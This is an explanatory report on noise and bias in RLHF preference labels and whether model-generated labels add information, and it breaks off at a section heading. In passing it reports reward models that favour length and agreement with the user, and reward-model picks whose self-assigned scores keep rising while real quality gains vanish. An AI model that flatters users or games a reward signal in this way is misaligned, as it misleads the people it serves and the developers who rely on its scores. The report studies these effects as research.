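# Mixing model-generated and human feedback for reward modelling: when it reduces label noise without adding information

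## Reward models and the errors in their training labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns numerical scores to an AI system's responses, with higher scores for better ones. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) use reward models when no program can check whether an answer is good, as with advice, explanations, stories or the refusal of a dangerous request. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

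Comparing two long answers carefully takes time and often expertise, so developers now mix people's choices with choices and comments from language models, and people do a smaller share of the labelling than before. The models' feedback might cancel some of the careless mistakes in human labels without adding any evidence about what the developers intended. Whether it does depends a good deal on which kinds of mistake the labels contain and how each kind affects a reward model during training.

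### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. If two responses have scores r1 and r2, then

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasoning behind the formula in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Each response has a utility for the reader, equal to its score plus a random disturbance, and the reader picks the response with the higher utility at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid formula. The model therefore assumes some randomness in people's choices.

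Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the log loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over all comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives response 1 a score of 1.2 and response 2 a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the rater chose response 1, the loss is 0.31 and a gradient of size 0.27 pushes the scores apart; if the rater chose response 2, the loss is 1.31 and a gradient of size 0.73 pushes them together. Over many labels, these gradients balance when 73% of the choices favour response 1. A reward model with enough data and flexibility therefore learns score differences that reproduce the proportions in its labels, whatever produced them, because the labels are its only information about quality.

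*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a 2024 survey, sorts model feedback by form into scores, two-way choices and text. For this report's question, the role of the feedback matters more than its form. A language model can add labels for pairs that no person has judged. It can also replace human labels altogether. GPT-4, for example, annotated UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). A model can filter human labels by selecting which ones to keep, discard or send back for a second look. It can also write critiques of a response's faults, which a human rater reads before choosing or a reward model receives as input before scoring.

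### What a label is a label of

A human label records what one person chose on one occasion. Developers usually want labels to reflect an intended target, which may be the choice a careful and well-informed reader would make under their guidelines, the choice most users would make, or compliance with a policy on dangerous requests. Nobody observes this target directly. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes the gap between human labels and the target to raters' missing knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. It also describes the familiar result that reward models give too much weight to length or to agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. A model label records the choice a language model makes on the same pair of responses, and it may match the human label, the intended target, both or neither.

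The distinction affects how developers interpret their tests. They commonly evaluate a reward model by measuring how often it predicts human labels held out from training. A reward model that has learned the raters' systematic errors will score higher on that test than one that has avoided them.

Labels depart from the target for different reasons. The simplest is a random slip, as when a rater misreads, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence, one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) picks out this worker and two others because their accuracy changed, so the case does not show how common the pattern is. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed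 three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical consecutive labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the late batches, where long runs were concentrated. Neither study concerns preferences, but if a comparison shows its two responses in random order, a rater who keeps clicking "left" produces random labels that carry no information about the responses and do not systematically favour any kind of response.

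Slips also become more frequent as the choice gets harder. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat comparisons of chatbot answers to their own queries, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6%, not far from chance, where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the 15-point gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. However, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a similar pattern when people rated responses singly and also compared them in pairs. The two methods contradicted each other in 58% of cases, mostly where the responses seemed close in quality.

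Systematic error shifts labels in one direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived. A hundred careful raters with this bias will all make the same mistake. Preferences for long or flattering answers are the best-known cases, and language models share them.

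The last reason labels disagree is that people want different things, which is not an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, searched the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for pairs on which raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them felt strongly. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 fit this description. They then coded samples of these pairs by likely cause, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity was the most common (38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample), followed by causes such as formatting and vague prompts. Mistakes in a response, which one rater may catch and another miss, played a part in only 14% and 24%. One divided pair consisted of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and it is hard to see what a correct label would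 be. The coding identifies a plausible reason for each split, but it cannot rule out that the rater who chose the longer answer was skimming.

This kind of disagreement seems wider than the available responses suggest. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models.

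Labelling mistakes and real differences in preference can look identical in the data. If 75% of labels favour response 1, everyone may prefer it and a quarter of the labels may be mistakes, or a quarter of people may prefer response 2. Bradley–Terry training gives the same scores in both cases. Collecting labels from more people does not distinguish them, but asking the same people again does, because mistakes change on repetition and settled preferences mostly don't. The distinction matters greatly for a labelling model, because "correcting" the minority labels brings them closer to the target if they are mistakes but removes a minority's view if they are real preferences.

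### What random flips do

Let p be the probability that a label would favour response 1 if nobody slipped. Now suppose that chance reverses each label with probability e, regardless of what it says. A label in favour of response 1 can then arise in two ways, from an unreversed vote for it or a reversed vote against it:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Flipping therefore multiplies the preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so the response preferred without flips is still preferred with them. At e = 0.25, a preference of 80% becomes one of 65%, and the corresponding Bradley–Terry score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.62 but stays positive.

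Label flipping increases the number of labels needed. The share of votes among n labels has a variance of q(1 − q)/n, so the number needed to establish which side of one half the true share lies on is proportional to q(1 − q)/(q − ½)². When p is close to 0.5, flipping hardly changes the numerator but multiplies the denominator by (1 − 2e)². A closely contested pair therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

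| Probability of a flip, e | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 2.8 times |
| 0.25 | 4 times |
| 0.30 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |

For example, a true preference of 60% needs about 96 clean labels before the lead reaches two standard errors, and 396 if a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped. Collecting more labels can therefore make up for random error, but it costs money. Lowering e even modestly, or adding many cheap labels with independent errors, can save a lot of money, and much of the practical appeal of model labels comes from these savings.

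Actual reward models see one or a few labels per pair and pool evidence across thousands of similar pairs, so the arithmetic need not carry over exactly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, also called Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the pairs and trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one halved when swaps reached 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs, which is between the two results, and somewhat earlier for lopsided pairs.

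Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranked the chosen response first, fell only slightly. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and at 30% its accuracy was still above 61%. We would expect this from the formula too, because shrinking a lead does not reverse it. Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. The gain from picking shrank as the swap rate rose and vanished at 50%, although the scores every reward model gave its own picks kept rising with the number of candidates.

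Wu also swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing those with the clearest preferences in one run and those with the narrowest in another. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, but swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it and reversed 40% of the reward model's rankings, almost as many as coin flips did (44%). In both runs e averages 0.3 over the dataset, well below one half, but every label in the targeted group is wrong. The derivation holds only if e is below one half for each kind of pair separately, and errors concentrated on one kind of pair are not random in the sense it requires.

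### Why a systematic error survives averaging

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a simple model of labels that lean. Suppose raters work under some distorting condition for a fraction f of the labels, and the condition shifts their probability of choosing response 1 by δ. Across the dataset the probability becomes

p + fδ.

This expression does not depend on the number of labels. If a fifth of the labels carry a shift of 0.15, the total shift is 0.03. Suppose the intended probability of preferring response 1 is 0.48, so that response 2 is slightly better. The shift raises the expected share of labels for response 1 to 0.51. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.05, which is too large to show which response the labels favour. With 10,000 labels, it falls to 0.005, so the expected share is two standard errors above an even split and the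 extra data strengthens the evidence for the wrong response.

An estimate from n labels has an expected squared error of (fδ)² + q(1 − q)/n, where q is now the shifted probability, and only the second term falls as n grows. A cleverer analysis of the same labels cannot remove the first term. If the errors are random flips, a developer who knows e can recover the original share by computing (q − e)/(1 − 2e). To correct a lean, the developer would have to know its size and direction on each kind of prompt. The developer cannot learn either from the labels, because a true share of 0.48 with a shift of 0.03 produces the same data as a true share of 0.51 with no shift. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as comparisons whose labels the developers have an independent reason to trust.

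Training the language model can then enlarge the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that, for a pair that would otherwise be evenly split, a shift of 0.03 moves the score difference by about 0.12. Developers train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, changing a score difference by Δr multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a change of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

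Correlation between raters' errors is a separate problem from systematic bias. It does not change the size of the bias, but it makes random error average out much more slowly than it would if the raters were independent. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material may err together. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the standard formula for clustered samples makes them equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for preference raters.

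### How often raters agree

The size of these errors is hard to measure in practice because nobody has a record of the intended target to check against. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters instead. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts, all with a master's degree or higher, compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428 overall and ranged from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation. The researchers had deliberately made the comparisons hard by removing the weaker reports beforehand.

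If every pair had one right answer and each expert erred independently with probability e, two experts would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 71.4% then implies that each erred about 17% of the time. Some of the disagreement over the arts is surely taste, so the rate of slips should be lower. Total error could still be higher than 17%, because raters who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer.

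A reward model can match human labels more often than the 71.4% rate at which two raters agree, though Lv and colleagues treat that figure as a practical ceiling for any reward model trained on such labels. A model that always predicts the more popular choice will match a new rater at least as often as two raters match each other. Under the simple error model above, it would match 83% of single labels and 92% of the majority verdicts of three raters. Agreement between raters limits how well one rater can predict another, but a reward model can do better than one rater because it has averaged over thousands of labels.

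Other recent figures vary widely around this one. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, above the 60–75% of earlier work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and model labels, people working without AI tools matched a set of trusted human labels on 81% of uncontroversial pairs and 76% of potentially controversial ones. At the low end, 50 online raters in Wu's study matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Older figures mostly fall in between. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two from 2022: about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth rater matched the majority of three others on 62.7% of 500 pairs, counting half a point when only the fourth rater or only the majority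 called a tie.

Some published values are far higher, usually because of selection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 comparisons with a weighted kappa of 0.890 (weighting penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones). It collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. Careful recruitment of specialists no doubt helped too. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar steps. When Zhang and colleagues put the discarded judgements back and computed preferences from the scores, kappa was 0.389, and for MultiPref it was 0.268. The high values measure agreement among the labels that were kept, so they are little guide to how reliably people judge a pair drawn at random. The filtering also removes honest differences of taste along with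 mistakes.

### Audits of the labels themselves

A second approach is to look for labels that seem wrong. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored the pairs in Anthropic-HH with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many agreed with the human label. None agreed for 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed for another 18.7%. Together, these make up over a quarter of the data, which the paper describes as having little or no support. This combined share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

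The eight reward models' judgments are not necessarily correct. Developers typically train such models on collections like UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so part of the quarter may only reflect differences between people and GPT-4. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three annotators re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each level of support, and also let them answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Where no reward model had supported the original label and the annotators also overruled it, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one pair from this unsupported group, someone asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply proposed a bed and toys, but the original rater preferred the reply that suggested talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs.

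When the three annotators disagreed, however, plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and taste (28%). In many harmlessness pairs both responses were bad, and the original task gave annotators no way to record that. If the small sample is representative, mistakes obvious enough for all eight reward models to flag make up at most 4 or 5% of the dataset. The rest of the suspicious quarter consists largely of close calls and differing standards. Relabelling those pairs, as the paper's proposed automatic cleaning method would do, would impose one answer on them without resolving the disagreement.

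Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people always have a preference when they give a label. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. They examined two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100, PRISM for chatbot responses and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of prompts. When the same person had scored two very similar items, they counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

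The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ enough in meaning to justify different scores. On the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. These percentages also do not apply to pairwise labels, because they come from ratings of single items, and ratings and comparisons often contradict each other in Bansal and colleagues' data.

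The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points lower for harm on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency is a sign of carelessness, the careless raters here were also more permissive, and averaging over more of them will not cancel that tendency. Some of the correlation between consistency and higher scores could also come from the scale, because it ends at 100 and a rater who scores nearly everything close to the top has little room to be inconsistent. The data also cannot show which group was closer to any intended standard of harm. But the example does show that random and systematic error are not always separate, since inattentive raters can also err in a consistent direction.

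A related safeguard is to ask people to explain their choices. In Wu's experiment with human raters, after a rater had picked a response, the next page sometimes showed the rejected one as the rater's selection and asked for a justification. Raters did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials, and several praised the response they had rejected. This makes written justifications weak evidence that the choice reflected a considered preference. It does not prove that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came afterwards and the raters could no longer see the two responses side by side.

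There is still no direct evidence for the most worrying mechanism, in which a change in raters' condition shifts many labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk document distress, high quotas and little support among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same contractors as preference raters. They hypothesise that strained raters may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation, and they include a plan for testing this. One test would check whether a rater's choices drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate, after allowing for topic and for changes in the guidelines. This requires knowing which rater produced each label and when, but preference datasets do not reliably include the rater's identity.

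## What it means for model feedback to add no information

Developers can correct a systematic lean in human labels only with evidence from outside those labels. Labels from a language model come from a different source, but whether they count as outside evidence depends on what "information" means. In the exact sense used in information theory, model labels add nothing to what a developer already has, and the proof takes only a few lines. The proof is sound, but it assumes that what the developer already has includes the labelling model, and that the developer has unlimited time to think.

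### Measuring information in bits

Let T be the intended target for one comparison, either response 1 or response 2. The uncertainty about T, or its entropy, is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of each answer. It is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely, 0.72 bits at odds of 80 to 20, and zero when the answer is certain. The mutual information between T and some piece of evidence Z is the average fall in this uncertainty on seeing Z:

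I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T | Z).

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) reviews these measures for settings where data are scarce. It also uses a conditional form, I(T; Z | D), which counts only what Z adds to the data D. This form helps choose which examples to label next, because it is zero for any example on which all models that fit D make the same prediction.

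Suppose two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and a rater picks the better one 70% of the time. After we see the rater's label, the odds are 70 to 30, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty. The label has therefore supplied 0.119 bits, about an eighth of the one bit needed to identify the better response.

### The claim and its proof

Now let T cover the targets for a whole dataset. Write X for the items (all the prompts and pairs of responses), Y for all the human labels, and M for a fixed labelling model, including its instructions. The model may see the human labels, for instance as examples in its prompt. Its own labels L are then

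L = g(X, Y, M, R),

where R is the randomness that language models use when they generate text. The claim is that I(T; L | X, Y, M) = 0. In words, for someone who already has the items, the human labels and the model, the model's labels carry no further information about the target.

To prove it, note that once X, Y and M are known, only R can change L. R is a set of dice rolls with no connection to what the developers want, so L is independent of T given the other three. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

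I(T; X, Y, M, L) = I(T; X, Y, M) + I(T; L | X, Y, M) = I(T; X, Y, M).

Expanding the left-hand side in the other order gives I(T; L) + I(T; X, Y, M | L). The second term cannot be negative, so I(T; L) ≤ I(T; X, Y, M). This is the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on evidence can increase the information it carries about its source. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) give the same argument for models that train on their own output and call such a pipeline information-closed.

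The proof covers anything the model produces, so L could also be a score, a critique or a thousand repeated verdicts. Repetition can still help because a model's verdicts vary between runs. When Li and colleagues had a language model check 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each, all 16 runs gave identical verdicts on every requirement for only 24% of the responses. Averaging the runs would remove that variation and leave the model's typical verdict. But M already determines the typical verdict, so more runs won't correct it if it is wrong.

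In work still in progress, the same researchers repeatedly trained a judge (a language model that assesses other models' responses) on its own earlier verdicts while keeping the responses the same. The judge accepted fewer responses in each round and eventually rejected nearly everything, though its individual critiques looked reasonable. The inequality rules out only the judge learning more about the target from its own verdicts. It doesn't predict the decline, since it is equally consistent with a judge that stayed as good as it was at the start.

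### Why single labels can still improve

The labels can still become more accurate. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all depend on the same question, such as whether a reply that admits uncertainty is better than one that bluffs, and raters get each one right 70% of the time. Raters will choose the reply that admits uncertainty in about 700 of them. A model that sees all the labels can infer the rule with near certainty and relabel every pair correctly. Each new label then carries almost a full bit of information about its own pair, compared with 0.119 bits for the old one.

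However, the new labels all repeat one fact, which the model learned from the old labels. For a single item i, I(T_i; L_i) is larger than I(T_i; Y_i) because L_i draws on the labels of the other 999 items. The dataset as a whole gains no information, and it loses the raters' original split. A revised split of 1,000 to 0 could have replaced one of 700 to 300 or 950 to 50, and a developer would need to know which to notice a dissenting minority.

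A reward model trained on the original 700 and 300 labels would learn the same rule without relabelling, since ordinary training also pools evidence across items. That is why accuracy fell so little when Wu swapped labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found the same resilience on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original HelpSteer2 labels and 75.7% when half of them were arbitrary.

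Relabelling would add nothing to an ideal training method, which already extracts everything the labels contain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on what a developer can gain from a set of comparisons, however the developer processes them. In its simplified setting, the quality of responses follows a bell curve, and the developer uses n comparisons to pick better responses than an uninformed system would. The average gain cannot exceed √(2 ln(1 + 2pn)) standard deviations of quality, where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If pn is 10,000, the ceiling is 4.45 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.94. The ceiling is the same for perfect and noisy labels, so cleaning the labels can bring a developer closer to it but can't raise it. The proof assumes that nothing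 except the comparisons reveals which responses are good, so it does not apply when a labelling model adds information from another source.

Real training methods are not ideal, and relabelling can recover some of what they miss. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which a classifier trains on noisy labels, predicts a label for each training example, and trains again on its predictions. The classifier averages the examples, each weighted by its label, so every wrong label pulls the average in the wrong direction. After the first round, the classifier gets most of the clear-cut examples right, including many whose given labels were wrong, so wrong labels distort the second average less. In one simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%.

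The gain from retraining depends on how far apart the classes are, how noisy the labels are and how much data there is. In a second simulation with the same amount of noise and data, but with the two classes closer together, retraining gave no improvement. The proof also requires a flip rate e close to one half and, with d features, a dataset size between roughly d/(1 − 2e)² (times a logarithmic factor) and d²/(1 − 2e)². Above that range, the first round is presumably already good enough. Das and colleagues got better results in practice by retraining only on examples where the prediction matched the given label. With labels they had randomised to protect privacy, this improved accuracy by 6.4% on a set of images and by 11.7% on a set of news articles. Preference data look less promising, because raters make more mistakes on close calls, which resemble the second simulation.

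Relabelling can also happen during reward-model training. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), the reward model trains for one pass over the data, and then each label moves part of the way towards the probability that the model now assigns to the recorded choice. Labels for well-covered comparisons stay close to the recorded choices because those comparisons have already shifted the model's scores. The scores for rarely seen comparisons have barely changed, so their labels move towards 50–50 before the model can memorise them. This reduces overfitting to labels with little support and, like retraining, uses no evidence beyond the original comparisons.

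### Whether the labelling model is already in hand

The labelling models that developers use are trained on much of what people have written, and the next section examines what information they contain about human preferences. For now, suppose one of them picks the better response 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the rater's.

| Evidence about one comparison | Information | Best guess is right |
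|---|---|---|
| Human label, 70% accurate | 0.119 bits | 70% |
| Independent model label, 80% accurate | 0.278 bits | 80% |
| Both | 0.355 bits | 80% |
| Human label and a model's copy of it | 0.119 bits | 70% |

In the third row, the rater and the model agree on 62% of items, and when they agree they are right 90.3% of the time, which leaves 0.459 bits of uncertainty. On the other 38%, the model is right 63.2% of the time, which leaves 0.949 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.645 bits, so the two labels together supply 0.355 bits. This is less than the sum of 0.119 and 0.278 because the labels partly repeat each other. Adding the human label doesn't make the developer's best guess more accurate than the model's label alone, since the developer should side with the model whenever the two differ. It does help the developer judge how far to trust each answer.

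A model that copies the rater's label adds no information to it, even if the model makes random copying mistakes. If the rater is right on 70% of items, and the model reproduces the rater's label 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, the model will be right on 66% of items. That looks like useful evidence, but anyone who has the rater's label can ignore the model's.

The independent model therefore adds 0.236 bits for someone who has only the human label. This is consistent with the proof, which treats M as already known. Apart from random draws, the item and the model determine the verdict, so under the proof's assumptions its 0.278 bits were available before anyone ran the model.

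Researchers draw this boundary in different places. Li and colleagues call a pipeline information-open if some signal S satisfies I(T; S | D) > 0, where D is the training data, and they count a judge or teacher model as such a signal if it stays frozen during training. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) likewise treats an AI label as new evidence about the human answer when the AI has used something missing from the item's recorded features. Both leave the labelling model, M, out of what is already known. This is right for a developer deciding whether to run a labelling model for the first time on human-labelled data, but a developer who has already run it and is considering another million labels for the same items should count M as known.

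A model's labels may contain no information about which reading of an instruction the developers intended. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives an example from content moderation. The instruction is to label comments as toxic or safe, and the developers mean that only literal insults are toxic, but the instruction doesn't mention sarcasm. The labelling model marks "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic, which is correct under another reasonable reading. Its labels would be the same whichever reading the developers had in mind, because it receives only the instruction.

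Suppose the two readings give different answers for 10% of comments. On each of these, a classifier trained on the model's labels will be wrong under one reading or the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, so under one of the readings it errs on at least 5% of comments. Anahtarci proves that this minimum, half the rate of disagreement, holds for every learning method and any number of labels. The labelling model can be accurate on average but uninformative where the readings differ. A clearer instruction may remove the minimum. In a test of a small Qwen model, one wording produced measurable ambiguity and a paraphrase produced none.

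*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) proves a similar result for linear models whose synthetic labels may contain a systematic error. As with a bias in human labels, the error cannot be detected from the labels alone. For example, if people have labelled only pairs of equal length, and a model favours the longer response in pairs of unequal length, its labels are equally consistent with a target that rewards length and with a length bias in the model.

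### Working out what the evidence already implies

Counting the labelling model as already in hand means assuming that someone has worked out its verdict on every item. Nobody can do this without running it, and the same goes for much of the evidence in the items themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes this into account. They begin with a set V of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to apply. The uncertainty H_V(T | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any can reach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

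I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | Z).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Their example is an intercepted message encrypted with a public key that the reader knows. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher and learn the sender's plans, but a reader with ordinary resources can predict nothing from the message. Decrypting it raises its usable information from about zero to a large amount. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

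This matters for labelling because raters have limited time. Say a rater must choose between two solutions to a long calculation, one of which contains a mistake. The solutions themselves determine which is correct, so in Shannon's sense even a perfect human label would add zero bits. A rater with two minutes may only be able to guess, which means zero usable bits. If a note points to the faulty line, the same rater might be right 95% of the time, which means 0.71 usable bits. Critiques written by models can help in this way, and a later section looks at how often they do.

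In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that computation can supply a great deal of learnable material. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone, and it seems wrong to say that it learned nothing because the rules were known. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrated it with three short deterministic programs, each of which applies a simple update rule 48 times to a random starting row of cells, and trained language models to predict the results. The models mastered one rule almost at once and made no progress on another, whose results were effectively random to them. They kept improving on the third throughout training, and it had the highest epiplexity.

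Finzi and colleagues point out, though, that the measure does not capture whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, and relevance is the difficulty with preference labels. Enough computing can find good chess moves because the rules determine who has won, but nothing in a pair of responses determines whether the developers want sarcasm treated as toxic. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a method that searches possible labellings of a large dataset for the one that best fits a small set of known labels. Faster computers shorten the search, but people still have to state the objective, define the categories and provide the first examples. Makrehchi calls generative models "label amplifiers", which seems apt for targets that people have to define.

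### Making new observations

The proof also assumes that the model uses only the items, the human labels and its own weights. If it looks up a source or queries a live database, its labels also depend on the retrieved information, W. The labels can then add up to I(T; W | X, Y, M) bits, which may be well above zero.

Running code does not always add information. The output of a self-contained program follows from its text, so running it only works out what the existing evidence implies. But if the program reads outside files, or must pass hidden tests written by the developers, the result gives the model information it could not have computed.

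Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such observations help a judge. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not give the cost. The answer was fluent and suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only the answer found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the same judge could also see the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

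They then compared three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. If mistakes fell evenly on both kinds of claim, the judgments would provide at most 0.02 bits of information per claim without the documents and at least 0.23 with them. The most expensive judge did worse without the documents than the cheapest did with them, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

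Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to the data processing inequality, since no judge can recover a distinction missing from its input. However, they did not estimate any information quantities, and three judges within two points of each other don't establish a limit for all judges. A model might also know some of the documents' contents from its training. Of the 81 specific predictions they recorded beforehand and tested, 32 succeeded. Most of the numerical predictions derived from theory failed, but the measured effect of the documents doesn't depend on the theory.

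Adding evidence sometimes made a judge less accurate. On news summaries, one judge had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% with the summary alone and 76.9% with the original article. When the researchers also gave it a good human-written summary, its accuracy fell to 61.8% because it began rejecting correct sentences that the human writer had left out. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. In theory, extra evidence can never reduce information. Xu and colleagues preserve this property by requiring that a reader always be able to ignore what it sees, but the judge apparently could not ignore the human-written summary.

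People can supply observations too, and users know things about their own requests that no labelling model has access to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, and asked two models to improve the answer with and without the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of cases in which the problem was fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. Where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, they asked a strong judge to choose between the two versions without seeing the complaint. It chose the fixed one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

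These results probably mix the two kinds of help. Some complaints point out errors that a careful reader could have found in the answer, so they save the model work without adding information. The measurement is also rough, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of the total. This excluded remarks such as a user's saying, after asking for a pasta recipe, that it should be vegan. Leaving such remarks out makes sense when training a model for everyone, but they are the clearest cases of new information, because the model could not have worked out the user's diet from the original request.

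## What a labelling model knows from its own training

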